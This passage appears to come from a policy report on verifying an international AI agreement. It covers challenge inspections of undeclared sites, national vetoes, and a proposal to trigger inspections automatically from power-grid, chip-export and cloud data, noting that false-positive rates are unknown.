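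Inspectors would also need access to undeclared sites. Under the draft, a challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a stronger right to such inspections, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that no state has used it. AMC Insights proposes that unusual computing activity trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. Its proposed monitoring network would draw on data from power grids, chip exports and cloud services. But Ansari found no published figures on how often other work would be misidentified as AI training from power data alone, so nobody knows how many inspections would be triggered by other computing, such as weather forecasting.
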